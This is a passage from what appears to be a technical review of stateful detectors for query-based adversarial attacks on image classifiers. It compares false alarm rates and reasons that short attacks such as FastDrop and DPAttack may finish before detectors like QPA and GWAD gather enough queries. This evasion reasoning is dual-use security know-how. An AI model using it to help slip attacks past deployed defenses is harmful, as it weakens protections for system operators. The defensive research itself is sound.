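| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0.00% (GWAD) |
| Infra-red pictures from the air | 16.92% | n/a | 1.29% (GWAD) |

QPA cut Blacklight's rate more than a hundredfold on the YouTube videos. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes in angle and lighting, which split harmless frames into several scattered clusters. Frames from a camera fixed on an unchanging scene might not split this way.

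GWAD helped much less with film frames. If almost nothing moves, the frames differ mainly by random camera noise. They are then like one picture with fresh noise added each time, so they give the same angles as a HopSkipJump batch, which probably explains many of the false alarms. The two-phase detector ignores such sequences, but for the same reason it may also ignore a HopSkipJump batch.

The two-phase detector flagged none of 100 sequences of successive camera stills per dataset. This is better evidence than its low false positive rate in the larger mixture, where Lee and colleagues had shuffled the stills and so removed any natural drift, such as a lorry driving slowly into view. But 50 successive stills from a mostly static camera may contain little drift, and a moving camera would be a harder test.

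### Short attacks and frequency-based attacks

Detectors need time to combine weak matches, and Fu and colleagues point out that detection based on query history pushes attackers to use fewer queries. None of the three studies of sequence-analysing detectors tested FastDrop, so what follows is inference.

A typical FastDrop attack takes about 13 queries, so it would end before the two-phase detector's second phase began. The first phase might still detect signs of the attack. With rounding steps of 80 levels, the rough calculation used earlier for Blacklight suggests that about 6 of the 75 windows would match between successive FastDrop queries, close to the threshold of 7. An operator could reject queries based on the first phase alone, but this would bring back the false alarms that the second phase is meant to remove.

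QPA examines only groups of more than 15 queries, so it can miss attacks that finish sooner. Li and colleagues attribute QPA's worst results under OARS to attacks that succeeded within ten queries.

The supplement to *Mind the Gap* reports that with only 16 queries, GWAD detected HopSkipJump every time and another label-only attack 99.4% of the time. FastDrop should leave a recognisable pattern, because the waves it deletes at each step are perpendicular to those it deleted before, giving cosines near zero. But FastDrop usually finishes before GWAD has collected even 16 queries. DPAttack can also finish within 20 queries, and Liu and colleagues tested it against only one stateful detector, Blacklight.

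Longer frequency-based attacks should be easier to catch, as the two-phase detector's result against f-mixup suggests. The other two studies tested neither frequency mixing nor the removal of frequency bands. The closest attack in both was QEBA, which can restrict its search to smooth patterns. That restriction should hardly affect GWAD. Even if an attacker uses only the 2,352 lowest-frequency waves of an ImageNet picture, two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.02, so the angles between the changes from query to query are almost the same as without the restriction.
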